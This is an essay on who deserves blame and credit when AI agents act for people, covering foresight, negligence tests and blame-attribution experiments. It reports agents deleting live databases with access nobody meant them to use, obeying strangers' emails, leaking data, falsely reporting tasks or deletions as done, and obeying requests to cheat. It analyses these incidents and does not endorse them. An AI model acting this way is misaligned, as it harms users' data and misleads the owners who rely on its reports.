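Philosophers have found other differences between praise and blame. Most recent work on responsibility deals with accountability, the kind that goes with resentment, indignation and guilt. In *Worthy of Praise*, Eshleman (2014) examines gratitude and esteem and concludes that being praiseworthy has more to do with attributability, which concerns what an action shows about the person who did it, and is not the positive counterpart of being blameworthy in the accountability sense.

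This fits the mirror case well. We can blame Crane just for failing to do something others could fairly demand of him, but to praise the founder we would want the rescue to show something good about him. It doesn't, because the agent would have done the same for a better or worse man.

*Praise* (Telech, 2022) describes a related difference in the motives that blame and praise require. Someone who knows that her action is wrong can deserve blame even if she is indifferent to the wrong, but knowing that an action is right does not seem to be enough for praise. She must also do it because it is right, which is why we think little of a man who returns a wallet only because of the security camera. The founder would certainly have wanted to save his data if he had known about the fault, but that wish played no part in saving it.

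The asymmetry is also limited because some praise depends on motive. Telech's main example is Alicia, who knows immigration law and spends several hours of a busy week helping Bader with his asylum application because he can't afford a lawyer. Suppose she has an AI agent complete the forms in ten minutes instead. She has shown less skill and given up less time, but she noticed that he was in trouble and helped him for his sake, so he still has good reason to thank her.

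Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention effort, talent and sacrifice, but not motive. Their second premise is therefore more convincing about credit for an accomplishment than about praise for kindness. Alicia can lose most of the credit for the legal work and keep much of the praise for helping, although spending several hours on the work herself would have been better evidence of how much she cared.

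In some ways, praise is no harder to deserve than blame. Telech notes that some philosophers think people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise even if they could not. For example, a woman who helps an injured stranger is no less praiseworthy because she is too kind to have walked past. He adds that undeserved blame is unfair to the person who receives it, but undeserved praise does not seem to be. Such praise may still be unfair to the person's rivals if they did their work themselves.

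### Plenty of volunteers

Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, argues that we should consider people's incentives as well as what they deserve. People generally like praise and want to avoid blame. One might therefore expect praise gaps to be easier to fill than blame gaps, since many people will volunteer to take the praise.

Nyholm, in *AI and the Risk of Undermining Human Responsibility*, argues the opposite, that praise gaps are harder to fill, because the criteria for deserving praise are different and people who hand over their tasks lose chances to show talent, effort and sensitivity to reasons. He had drawn a similar conclusion in a 2024 talk in Hong Kong, *AI, Positive and Negative Responsibility Gaps, and Two Asymmetries*.

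An organisation can address a potential blame gap by giving a competent person the time and authority to check what its agents do. If she neglects the job and an agent does harm, she is negligent, so there is someone to blame. But the organisation can't make her deserve praise by appointing her. It can only give her work that she has a chance to do well, and she has to do it well to deserve praise.

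Incentives also affect how far we should trust what people say. A user who claims credit for an agent's work has a reason to exaggerate her part. Grigorev had no such reason when he admitted that he had relied too much on his coding agent, so his admission is better evidence. A company can advertise its agent's successes as its own while its terms of service make the user responsible for every mistake. The user then keeps the blame and loses the credit, as the asymmetry predicts, but only because the company wrote the terms that way.

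Telech reports Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's argument that people who have done well still lack the standing to praise themselves if they never praise others for similar actions. An example would be a manager who calls her own AI-assisted report an achievement but dismisses a colleague's as the work of a machine.

### Whether anything is missing

Tigard, who denies that technology creates gaps in blame, replied to Danaher and Nyholm in 2021 that there are no achievement gaps either. He argues that a gap exists only if it seems fitting to praise someone when there is no one it is fitting to praise. But once we learn that there is no one to praise, praise stops seeming fitting. For example, if you are touched by a birthday greeting from an old friend and then learn that her calendar sent it automatically, you don't look for someone else to thank.

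This argument is more persuasive for praise than for blame. People who learn that no human chose to bomb the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example may still feel that someone ought to answer for the bombing, but nobody feels that someone ought to get credit for the birthday greeting.

However, Tigard accepts that automation can deprive workers of the chance to achieve something. Scripter observes that this loss is what matters, whether or not we call it a kind of responsibility gap. The asymmetry between blame and credit doesn't depend on that label either, since it requires only that users deserve less credit. Tigard doubts that the supervisors of a largely automated workplace deserve much praise for what it produces.

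Scripter's own objection is that Danaher and Nyholm have not established that automation will leave fewer opportunities for achievement overall. He accepts the weaker claim that it will remove some opportunities.

Scripter's main example is medical diagnosis. If software can recognise a cancer as well as a leading specialist can, the specialist's skill counts for less. But a rural doctor with the same software can now save patients she would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this achievement spread, where a machine takes over a subordinate task and more people can then achieve the larger aim. The doctor may also have more time for surgery or for comforting her patients, which he calls an achievement swap. He finds the same pattern in less prestigious work. When cash machines took over handing out money, bank tellers could spend more time advising customers.

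Scripter considers the objection that saving more patients isn't a greater achievement if the machine has made it easy. He imagines a healer who cures any illness with a touch of her finger. She does enormous good, but it takes her no effort, so she achieves very little. He replies that a doctor with diagnostic software is different because the rest of her work is still difficult.

The reply is sound as long as the doctor still does the rest of the work. But an AI agent can also take over many of the tasks around the automated one, which makes its user more like the healer. Scripter does not predict whether the gains will exceed the losses, which he regards as an empirical question.

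Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their own examples, the Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route that an algorithm has chosen. Choosing the route was never much of an achievement, and the work is still physically hard. But the worker has lost control over her own movements and is under constant surveillance. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap, and he worries that managers who mistake it for an achievement gap will respond with competitions and awards.

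His distinction matters for blame too. A worker who has to follow the machine's instructions loses some of the control that blame requires. If the algorithm sends her to the wrong shelf, she is not at fault for going there. Likewise, the man who placed AlphaGo's stones deserved neither credit for the four games it won nor blame for the one it lost. The asymmetry applies much less to people whom a machine directs than to people who direct an agent.

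### Conductors, coaches and users

People who direct others often get a great deal of credit. We praise a conductor for a concert and a football coach for a trophy, though neither of them plays. If they deserve that praise, perhaps the user of an AI agent does too.

Conductors and coaches deserve credit because the result depends on their judgement. They decide what to aim for, choose people who can do it, notice what is going wrong and reject work that isn't good enough, so the same orchestra would give a worse concert under a worse conductor.

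We can likewise ask how much worse a user's result would have been if someone less able had used the same agent. Suppose an architect asks an agent for forty plans for a school. She rejects most of them because the corridors would be dangerous in a fire, sees a promising idea in one that is otherwise poor, and spends a week developing it with the agent. A less able user would have accepted the first plan that looked attractive. The architect's work is a lot like a conductor's, and she deserves credit for the school even though she didn't draw it.

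If she had typed one sentence and accepted whatever came back, almost anyone could have replaced her. The founder in the mirror case is even easier to replace, since he did not know there was anything to direct.

*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, a 2024 paper on psychedelics, virtual reality and AI as aids to moral improvement, makes a similar distinction. It argues that an aid undermines a person's achievement if it bypasses her effort and ability, but not if it builds on them. An AI agent can do either, depending on how she uses it.

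The question about a less able user does not settle every case. Suppose an editor patiently checks three hundred references supplied by an agent and finds them all correct. A lazy editor would have published the same text, so she deserves no extra credit for the text, but she does deserve some for her care. Checking the references may have been her duty. According to Telech, philosophers disagree about whether people can deserve praise for doing what they were obliged to do, but someone who keeps a difficult promise seems to deserve it, and her checking is similar. Checking also protects her from blame, so taking the role seriously can improve a user's position on both credit and blame.

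Directing software still differs from directing people. A good coach usually improves her players, and has to win their trust and settle their quarrels. Most users get an agent ready-made, and it doesn't need encouragement. Choosing the agent may also take little skill if they pick the most popular one.

It is also harder to say who deserves the rest of the credit. In the Big Think interview, Nyholm compares AI to a ghostwriter who writes most of a novel, or to the staff who write a politician's speech. The politician may deserve some praise for choosing to say those things in public and standing by them, but the staff deserve the praise for the writing. If an AI system wrote the speech, Nyholm suggests that "no one really deserves credit".

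The user may instead deserve credit for something else, such as writing good prompts. In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen won a prize in a Sony photography competition with an image he had co-produced with generative AI. He turned the prize down, saying that people who rely on such tools deserve no credit as photographers, and suggested calling them "promptographers". Prompting can take skill, but it is a different skill from photography.

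### Whether the credit goes to someone else

Perhaps the credit that users lose passes to the developers, who voluntarily put years of skilled effort into the model. But the developers did not know about the clean-up job in the mirror case or intend for anyone to do it.

If developers can be to blame for the kinds of error they should have foreseen, it seems fair that they can also deserve credit for the kinds of success they worked towards. For example, developers who trained a model to find faults in software can take some credit whenever it finds one, but much less if it does something useful that they never tried to make it do.

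Another suggestion is that the credit belongs to the people whose work trained the model. An agent that repairs a database draws on code and explanations from huge numbers of programmers, many of whom put skill and effort into what they wrote. But they were working on other problems, and most had no idea that anyone would use their work this way. The result would usually have been the same if any single one of them had written nothing.

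Someone who writes a medical textbook is in a similar position when a reader saves a patient's life. The writer deserves credit for the book, and perhaps the reader's gratitude, but did not save the patient. The programmers might also have a claim to payment or acknowledgement if a company profits from their work, but that claim would not depend on whether they deserve praise for the repair.

Both suggestions depend on the assumption that when a user loses credit, someone else must gain it. But credit, like blame, has no fixed total. If a tourist rides a cable car up a mountain, she gets no credit for climbing it. The engineers deserve credit for the cable car, but they don't get credit for climbing the mountain either, since nobody climbed it.

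## What the principal could foresee and prevent

Matthias and those who trace blame to an earlier choice disagree about what a person must be able to foresee to be blamed. Anyone who works with coding agents could have known that one might some day delete something important, though nobody could have known that an agent would delete PocketOS's database on 24 April while trying to fix a mismatched credential. Whether Crane has an excuse depends on whether he had to be able to foresee that particular deletion or only the general risk.

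### How exact foresight has to be

Suppose John presses a button on the wall of a gym. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how philosophers disagree about foresight. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he could foresee exactly that kind of event. Others, including John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think it is enough if he could foresee that somebody might get hurt.

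One of Vargas's examples is Jeff, who at fifteen trains himself to be a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off long-serving employees with needless rudeness. Vargas argues that no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen this. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2011) sets out Fischer and Tognazzini's reply, which is that the outcome can be described in more or less detail: Jeff fires those particular people on that day, he fires some employees despicably at some point, or he treats some people badly. A boy of fifteen can foresee that becoming a jerk will lead him to treat people badly, and they think that is enough foresight for him to be responsible.

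We can also describe the PocketOS deletion more or less exactly: an agent deleted this volume with this token, an agent destroyed live data using access that nobody meant it to use, or an agent did some damage. If we used the most exact description, we would excuse almost everyone, because even someone who had watched nine agents delete nine databases could say that the tenth deletion happened differently. Everyone knows that machines can go wrong, so we would excuse nobody if we used the vaguest description.

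Kiener gave no rule for choosing between such descriptions, but one possible rule is that a person must foresee enough to see that a particular precaution is worth taking. A narrower token would have blocked the deletion whatever had prompted the agent to attempt it, so Crane did not need to foresee the mismatched credential. The dentist whose agent writes to her patients' spouses about their affairs would never have thought of that, but she might have foreseen that the agent could send one patient's details to another. If that risk was reason enough to restrict whom it could write to, she should have done so, and the restriction would also have kept the affairs private.

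American negligence law works in a similar way. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that plaintiffs describe a risk in general terms, while defendants describe the exact chain of events and call it freakish. Most courts do not ask whether the exact injury was foreseeable when deciding whether someone was careless. If two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they were equally negligent.

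Courts also ask whether the harm was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. Suppose a shopkeeper should have set a spending limit on her AI agent because it might waste money. Without a limit, the agent orders far too much paint, and a stack of tins falls on a courier. A limit would have prevented the injury, but its purpose would have been to prevent waste, so she seems blameworthy only for the waste.

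Knowing what kind of error to expect does not always help the principal prevent it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. It replies that the law is concerned only with foreseeable risks and the precautions against them. But a doctor may know that her software misreads one scan in a thousand without knowing which one. If she checks every scan as carefully as she would without the software, she gains nothing from using it. Backups and narrow access tokens, by contrast, limit the damage even when no one knows which error is coming. Selbst's point is therefore strongest where an error can be prevented only by recognising it.

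### What a user should have heard about

Vargas also describes Paulina, who takes her small son to a park on her first visit to Florida. She has never thought about the local wildlife. When an alligator appears, she freezes, and it takes the child. Fischer and Tognazzini think she was negligent not to find out about such dangers beforehand. Timpe suggests a rough test that would explain why: a person is to blame for not knowing something only if most people in a similar position would have known it.

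By this test, publicised failures change what users can be blamed for. The press covered Replit's deletion of a customer's data in 2025, so the founder of a software company had good reason by April 2026 to know that coding agents could destroy live databases. A florist who used an agent to update her website might reasonably not have known. After the PocketOS story, a founder who does as Crane did and keeps his only backups on the same volume as his data has less excuse than Crane had.

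News of a failure shows only that it can happen, and users also need to know roughly how often it does. Spectacular deletions get more attention than small billing errors, which may do more damage in total. Reports about one model may not apply to its successor. A user also sees advertisements that promise guardrails, and it would be unfair to expect her to know every warning on the internet while ignoring what the seller told her. It would also be unfair to judge her by what became known later. Abungu notes that courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

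Developers have to know more. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites American cases that hold a seller responsible for knowing whatever reasonable testing would reveal, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying that no customer had complained yet. The paper would also assume that a developer knows about every risk its training data reflects. That assumption is too broad, because a large model's training data mention nearly every risk anyone has written about, including many that have nothing to do with how the model will behave.

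Abungu argues that developers should not be able to plead unpredictability, because they chose it. They could have built simpler systems that people can understand, but preferred models that are more accurate and harder to explain. He therefore wants courts in personal injury cases to accept that physical harm from an autonomous agent is foreseeable to its developer. His argument would be stronger if simpler systems could do the same work, but a small decision tree, though easy to understand, can't repair software or arrange a hospital's operations. Choosing an unpredictable design might therefore be reasonable, but developers who choose one know that the system will need wider margins for error, and they are to blame if they leave those out.

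A person also deserves less praise for using an agent in a way that is already well known. The first person to realise that an agent could find a certain kind of fault had a good idea, but once everyone knows that agents can find such faults, using one to do so shows ordinary competence.

### What a precaution is worth

Even a foreseeable harm may not be worth preventing. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, put the test for negligence as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

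B < P × L,

where B is the cost (or burden) of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss. P × L is the expected loss.

These invented figures illustrate the formula. A small company gives an agent access to its customer database. If the agent deleted the database, it would cause a $200,000 loss, mostly to customers. A separate backup would cost $150 a month and prevent the whole loss.

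If the chance of a deletion is 1 in 500 each month, the expected loss is $400, and not paying for the backup is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only $40, and a careful owner may do without the backup. The expected loss equals the price of the backup at a chance of about 1 in 1,300. So the owner needs to know whether the risk is above or below that figure, but not when or how a deletion will happen.

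She can hardly tell from her own experience which risk she faces, because she would probably go five years without a deletion in either case. The chance of that is 89% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower.

The developer can find out much more easily, by counting reports of lost data. If 100,000 companies use the agent in this way, about 200 of them lose their data each month at the higher risk, and about 20 do at the lower risk.

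Even if all 100,000 owners are careful and rightly decided against the backup, the lower risk will still produce about 20 losses a month, totaling $4 million. If the losses are independent, most months will have between 11 and 29. The developer can predict the total almost as well as an insurer predicts house fires, though not which companies will be affected.

The formula can therefore give a different result for the developer. Suppose the developer could prevent these deletions by building in a delay, at a cost of $500,000 a month, or $5 for each user. That is far less than the $40 per user it would save, so the developer would be negligent if it left the delay out, even though no user was negligent. Matthias was right that an error rate can't be used to predict which machine will fail, but the developer can see that the delay is worth building without knowing which one will.

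If the developer has already taken every precaution worth its cost, nobody is negligent for the losses that remain. Königs would probably call them accidents. The victims may be less willing to, since the developer knew roughly how many victims there would be and made money from the product anyway. That seems a good reason to compensate them, which would cost $40 per user each month, but a poor reason to blame anyone for taking a reasonable risk.

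The formula has its own weaknesses, because it treats all losses as sums of money and leaves out who bears them. An owner who risks her own records to save $150 is at worst imprudent, but if the records belong to her customers, she is risking other people's property. Many people would also reject the calculation if the loss were a life.

Moral philosophers have a less exact version. Timpe argues that the more serious a harm would be, the less likely it has to be before we can blame someone for ignoring it. He imagines two equally skilled jugglers in a busy station, one juggling watches borrowed from passers-by and the other juggling glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but the second has to think much harder about whether she should be juggling. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) suggests that courts ask similar questions about AI, including whether unpredictable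 behaviour could do serious harm and whether a human can override it.

An owner who buys the backup when the risk is 1 in 500 has only done what she should. If she buys it when the risk is just 1 in 5,000, paying from her own profits to protect her customers, she has done more than anyone could demand and deserves some praise, even if the agent never deletes anything.

### One agent with several jobs

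So far the agent has had one job. Suppose a self-employed illustrator uses a single agent to answer her mail, buy her materials, prepare her tax return and maintain her website's code. She has a good reason for each permission, but the agent can use information or access from one job in any of the others. Four jobs create twelve routes from one job to another, such as from mail to purchases or from purchases to taxes, and a fifth job would raise the number to twenty. She may have thought carefully about each job without considering these routes.

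The PocketOS agent followed such a route when it used a token made for managing web domains to delete a storage volume. Email opens another route, because anyone can send it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up several agents with email, chat, files and the power to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to disclose an identity number but handed over the whole email that contained it.

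Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of a reliable model of whom they served and what they owed to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, most recent or most forceful. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and can't reliably tell which parts are orders. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard the weakness as part of how these systems work, and think better engineering may reduce it but will not simply remove it.

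In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. The agent wiped its own email set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall, and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the software framework or the provider of the model.

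The owner in that case was running an experiment to find out what would happen, so he could hardly be blamed for the result. The illustrator's position is different because, since the study appeared, people who let one agent both read strangers' mail and spend money have had a published warning that a stranger may try to give it orders. But the study doesn't supply a figure for P in Hand's formula. Its participants were trying to break the agents, and it was designed to show that such failures occur, not how often. Some attempts failed, and one agent warned another about a suspicious request. The illustrator can still see that the possible loss is large and the precaution is easy to take. She can use one agent to read her mail and another, which never sees the mail, to make payments.

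She also can't check all her agent's work equally well. She will notice a rude email or the wrong paper, but she may not notice an error in her tax return, which she delegated because she doesn't understand tax. Her website may look perfect and still expose her customers' addresses. She can't rely on the agent to tell her about such problems, since several agents in the experiment reported tasks as done when they were not.

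Relying on work that one can't check is not careless in itself. People do it whenever they hire an accountant, but the accountant accepts responsibility for the tax return and has a reputation to lose. With an agent, the illustrator needs some other protection, such as paying an accountant to review the return once a year. If the review would cost more than the likely errors, she may be blameless for a mistake in the return. She may still be negligent about a purchase that she could have checked in a minute.

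Her claim to credit varies too. She deserves some credit if she uses her knowledge of the trade to notice and correct a commission that the agent has priced too low. If the agent finds a tax allowance she has never heard of, she benefits but can't claim credit for finding it.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law can usually assign responsibility if the user has control or the developer can foresee the harm, and that agentic AI weakens both control and foresight. When an agent has several jobs, for example, the developer doesn't know which accounts the illustrator will connect, and she doesn't know how the model will behave once they are connected. But each knows enough to take precautions. The developer can make the agent ask before it uses access from one job in another, and the illustrator can keep her accounts separate. Harm that neither could have guarded against is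 possible, but it should be much rarer than harm that neither predicted.

### When not knowing is convenient

The illustrator wants her agent to behave well. Other principals benefit when their agents misbehave, so they have a reason not to check too closely what the agents do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine.

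Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so a reported six paid six cents. The true total was 35, which meant that lying could earn them at most 25 cents more. In the first experiment, with 597 people, some reported the rolls themselves and others had to instruct a machine to report for them. In the second, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were nearly the same in both:

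| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Honest | Cheated partly or fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | 95% | 5% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% | About 25% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | About 85% |

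The last figure needs some care because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent, far more than if they had been choosing at random. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the false reports instead of counting honest people.

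A separate group who saw the training examples mostly predicted the machine's behaviour correctly, which suggests that the participants knew what they were asking for. There was no similar check for the dial, but in this game the only way to raise the profit was to lie. A participant who chose maximum profit could perhaps say that she never told the machine to lie, but she could not say that she had an honest method in mind.

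When other participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating, and in the die game they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. But the institute reports that human agents obeyed 42% of the requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. The risk that an employee will object to a vague, greedy order may keep the person giving it honest. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

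The effect also occurs when people delegate to other humans. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated a decision about donating money tended to choose the human agents who would give least. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about a shared danger. So delegation does not always make people behave worse, and its effect may depend largely on whether it gives them a way to avoid blame.

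A principal who avoids finding out so that she can deny knowing has a poor excuse. Timpe quotes Thomas Aquinas, who counts ignorance as voluntary when a man wishes not to know "that he may have an excuse for ...". Her avoidance is also evidence that she suspected something, since otherwise she would have had nothing to avoid.

A principal may instead be indifferent. She never wondered how the agent would make its money, but she would have given the same order if she had known. Timpe argues that this kind of ignorance does not excuse her either, because it made no difference to what she did. In his example, adapted from Aquinas, a hunter shoots at what he thinks is a deer and kills an enemy he had been planning to murder. It is hard to know what a principal would have done had she known. Her reaction afterwards offers some evidence, though people can fake surprise.

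An honest principal may also give a vague order. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent "make me lots of money" and returns to find, to his horror, that it has organised a pyramid scheme. Unlike the goal in the die game, his instruction has many legal interpretations, and he intended one of them. He is not a fraudster, but he may still have been negligent, depending on how likely such behaviour was and how easily he could have prevented it. In the experiments, the most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that expressly forbade false reports. Such a sentence takes a few seconds to write, though it did not always work.

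A principal is not blameworthy merely because she benefited from the cheating, since the horrified user benefited too. Her blame depends on what she does once she has reason to ask questions. The Max Planck Institute mentions a ride-hailing company whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. A company might not foresee this on the first day. If it then watches its income rise for a year without asking why, it can no longer say that it had no chance to find out. If it learns the reason and keeps the money, it no longer has the excuse of ignorance.

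Köbis and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. A designer who offers a dial marked "maximize profit", with no mention of how, shares the blame if she can foresee how people will use it. She could make the agent describe its plan and ask for approval before it starts. This would delay honest users by about a minute and prevent dishonest ones from claiming they didn't know what the agent planned to do.

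Taking credit for an agent's results can also undermine a principal's claim that she didn't know how it achieved them. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to double revenue, and it does so by inventing customer reviews. If she accepted a bonus for her "strategy" before anyone discovered the reviews were fake, she was claiming to know how the money came in. Either she did know, and is to blame for the fraud, or she took credit for something she hadn't tried to understand.

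## Whom people blame and credit in experiments

In most experiments on this subject, researchers write a short story in which someone uses an AI system and something goes wrong or right. Paid online participants then rate how much blame, responsibility or credit each party should get. The researchers change a detail of the story for some participants and see whether the ratings change.

These studies can show how people give blame and credit, but not who deserves them, since most people could blame a careful user and be wrong. The results still matter because people like the volunteers serve on juries, and anyone thinking of using an agent has good reason to wonder how others will judge her if it fails. Some of the philosophical arguments also appeal to common reactions. Da Silva measures a responsibility gap partly against robust intuitions, though a quick rating of a story may not reflect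 a robust intuition.

### An agent that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a fictional user, Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" without saying how. The system compares its options and hacks into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Volunteers from the United Kingdom and the United States rated how far Henry and the AI had each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so a volunteer could blame both fully or neither at all.

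In the first of five studies, 50 people gave the AI 78 points of blame on average and Henry 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the loss, giving it 68 points and Henry 38. Their written explanations most often mentioned intent and foresight, followed by the AI's autonomy.

The next three studies each had about 160 participants and changed who did what. These were the average blame ratings:

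| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | not in the story |
| The AI asks for money, and Henry chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | not in the story |
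| Henry tells the AI to hack, after the developer ignored a worrying test | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Henry asks for money and the AI chooses to hack, after the developer skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When Henry ordered the hack, people blamed him far more than the AI that carried it out. When the AI chose the hack, they blamed the AI more. It made no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. This is odd, because in the story where the AI chose both, Henry never asked for anything. He only mentioned that he had political plans and wanted to raise money for a campaign, and the AI robbed the bank to gain influence of its own. People still gave him 49 points of blame. They may have been looking for a human to blame, or just avoiding the bottom of the scale. A rating for an uninvolved bystander would have helped show which.

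Swapping the roles showed that people blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. Henry got 94 points of blame for choosing to hack the bank, and the AI got 74 for the same choice. Henry got 50 for giving the vague instruction, and the AI got 26.

Blame for Henry fell from 50 to 36 when the story included a developer who had skipped proper tests, while blame for the AI hardly changed. Henry's blame fell even though this version also made him look worse, because he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The drop is only just statistically significant and compares people from two separate studies, so it needs to be replicated.

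A fifth study, again with 160 people, found a similar drop in Henry's blame without adding anybody. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When these had chosen the hack, participants gave the model 70 points of blame, the tool 79 and Henry only 28. They had not been asked to divide a fixed amount of blame, and there is no good reason why a user should be less to blame because his software has two components. A company might still find it useful to describe its product that way to protect its customers or itself from blame.

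Carro and Lagnado say that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. But the gap concerns what people deserve, and the developer in the study was plainly negligent. Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are to blame, so he could accept the developer's 82 points without giving up his argument.

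### A lending team with an AI member

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran four studies with 1,801 English-speaking volunteers, all about a bank employee who processed loans in a team of two. The other member was a colleague for half the volunteers and an AI system for the rest. In each scenario, an investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, but did not establish which member had caused it.

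The volunteers divided the responsibility by moving a slider between the two members. At 100, it all belonged to the employee, and at 0 it all belonged to the partner. In some studies the volunteers imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else:

| Study | Participants | Employee in the story | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The volunteer | 48 | 41 |
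| 2, serious error | 602 in both versions | Someone else | about 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor error | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | The volunteer | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | The volunteer | 56 | 45 |

The employee's share of the blame was 7 to 14 points larger with an AI partner in every comparison. This held even when the volunteers were judging themselves and had an obvious motive to blame the machine. It also held whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up file numbers and caused another team some overtime.

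Individual answers varied a good deal around these averages. When people judged someone else who had a human partner, most stayed close to an even split, but when the partner was an AI, their answers about the serious error were about twice as spread out. In the first study, the volunteers still gave the AI slightly more than half. People therefore give the human a larger share than they would in a human team, but that share is not always more than half.

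Nyilasy and colleagues think autonomy explains the effect. In the second study, people regarded the employee as much freer to act than the AI, and in a statistical analysis this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect. But the volunteers rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. The researchers also had not registered their plans in advance, a step that makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

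Their further claim that an even split would have been right, because the stories gave no reason to suspect either member, is doubtful. Unlike an employee, a program cannot, in the ordinary sense, agree to check the team's work or object to a bad procedure. Calderonio's point about delegation applies here, since nobody on the software's side has accepted responsibility for its half of the job.

### Why the two sets of results differ

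People blamed the AI more than the user in the bank robbery, but in most of the lending studies they held the human more responsible than the AI. These results conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. Carro and Lagnado compared Henry with the AI in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who has an AI partner with one who has a human partner. Someone could blame the AI more than Henry and still think a human accomplice would have taken more of the blame off him. The role swap suggests that many people think something like this, since they gave a human more blame than an AI for the same decision.

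The stories also differ in how clear the cause is. In the robbery story, the AI examines several options and decides to hack the bank, and Henry did not ask for a crime. In the lending stories, nobody knows who made the mistake, so people have to rely on general beliefs about workplaces, where employees usually control the software. When the AI in Carro and Lagnado's story only carried out orders, their volunteers, too, blamed the human more.

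The choice of rating scale can also affect the results. On a single slider, the employee's share has to rise whenever the AI's share falls. A volunteer who thinks software can't be responsible for anything must give the employee 100, even if she thinks the employee did hardly anything wrong. With separate scales, she could give both a low rating.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two groups of researchers used different crimes, roles and scales. A good test would keep the lending story and add a log showing that the AI had rejected the applicants against the employee's advice. If the explanation is right, participants should shift most of the responsibility to the AI. Employees would also have a practical reason to want good records, since without them people may hold the human responsible by default.

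### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

An American court can't find an AI system at fault, because the law does not treat it as a person. Jurors who would have blamed the system have to blame someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examined whom they blamed.

The 199 American participants acted as mock jurors, and each judged two of four cases. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her videos and convinced her husband that they had kidnapped her. In another, which resembles the PocketOS deletion, an AI system deleted business data on a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. After learning how American law defines fault, the participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear any fault, and the participants divided it again among the other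 three.

Only 36% of the participants assigned the AI any fault in either of their cases, and it received none in three-quarters of all judgments. Participants faulted the AI more often when the deployer had helped to cause the harm. They assigned it some fault in 37% of judgments about the deleted data, but in only 16% of those about the fake kidnapping. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deletion because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

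The researchers report that blame "leaks" from the AI to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. The range is so wide because there are two ways of deciding what counts as a leak. Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript make the difference clear. All three had begun with the same division of fault:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
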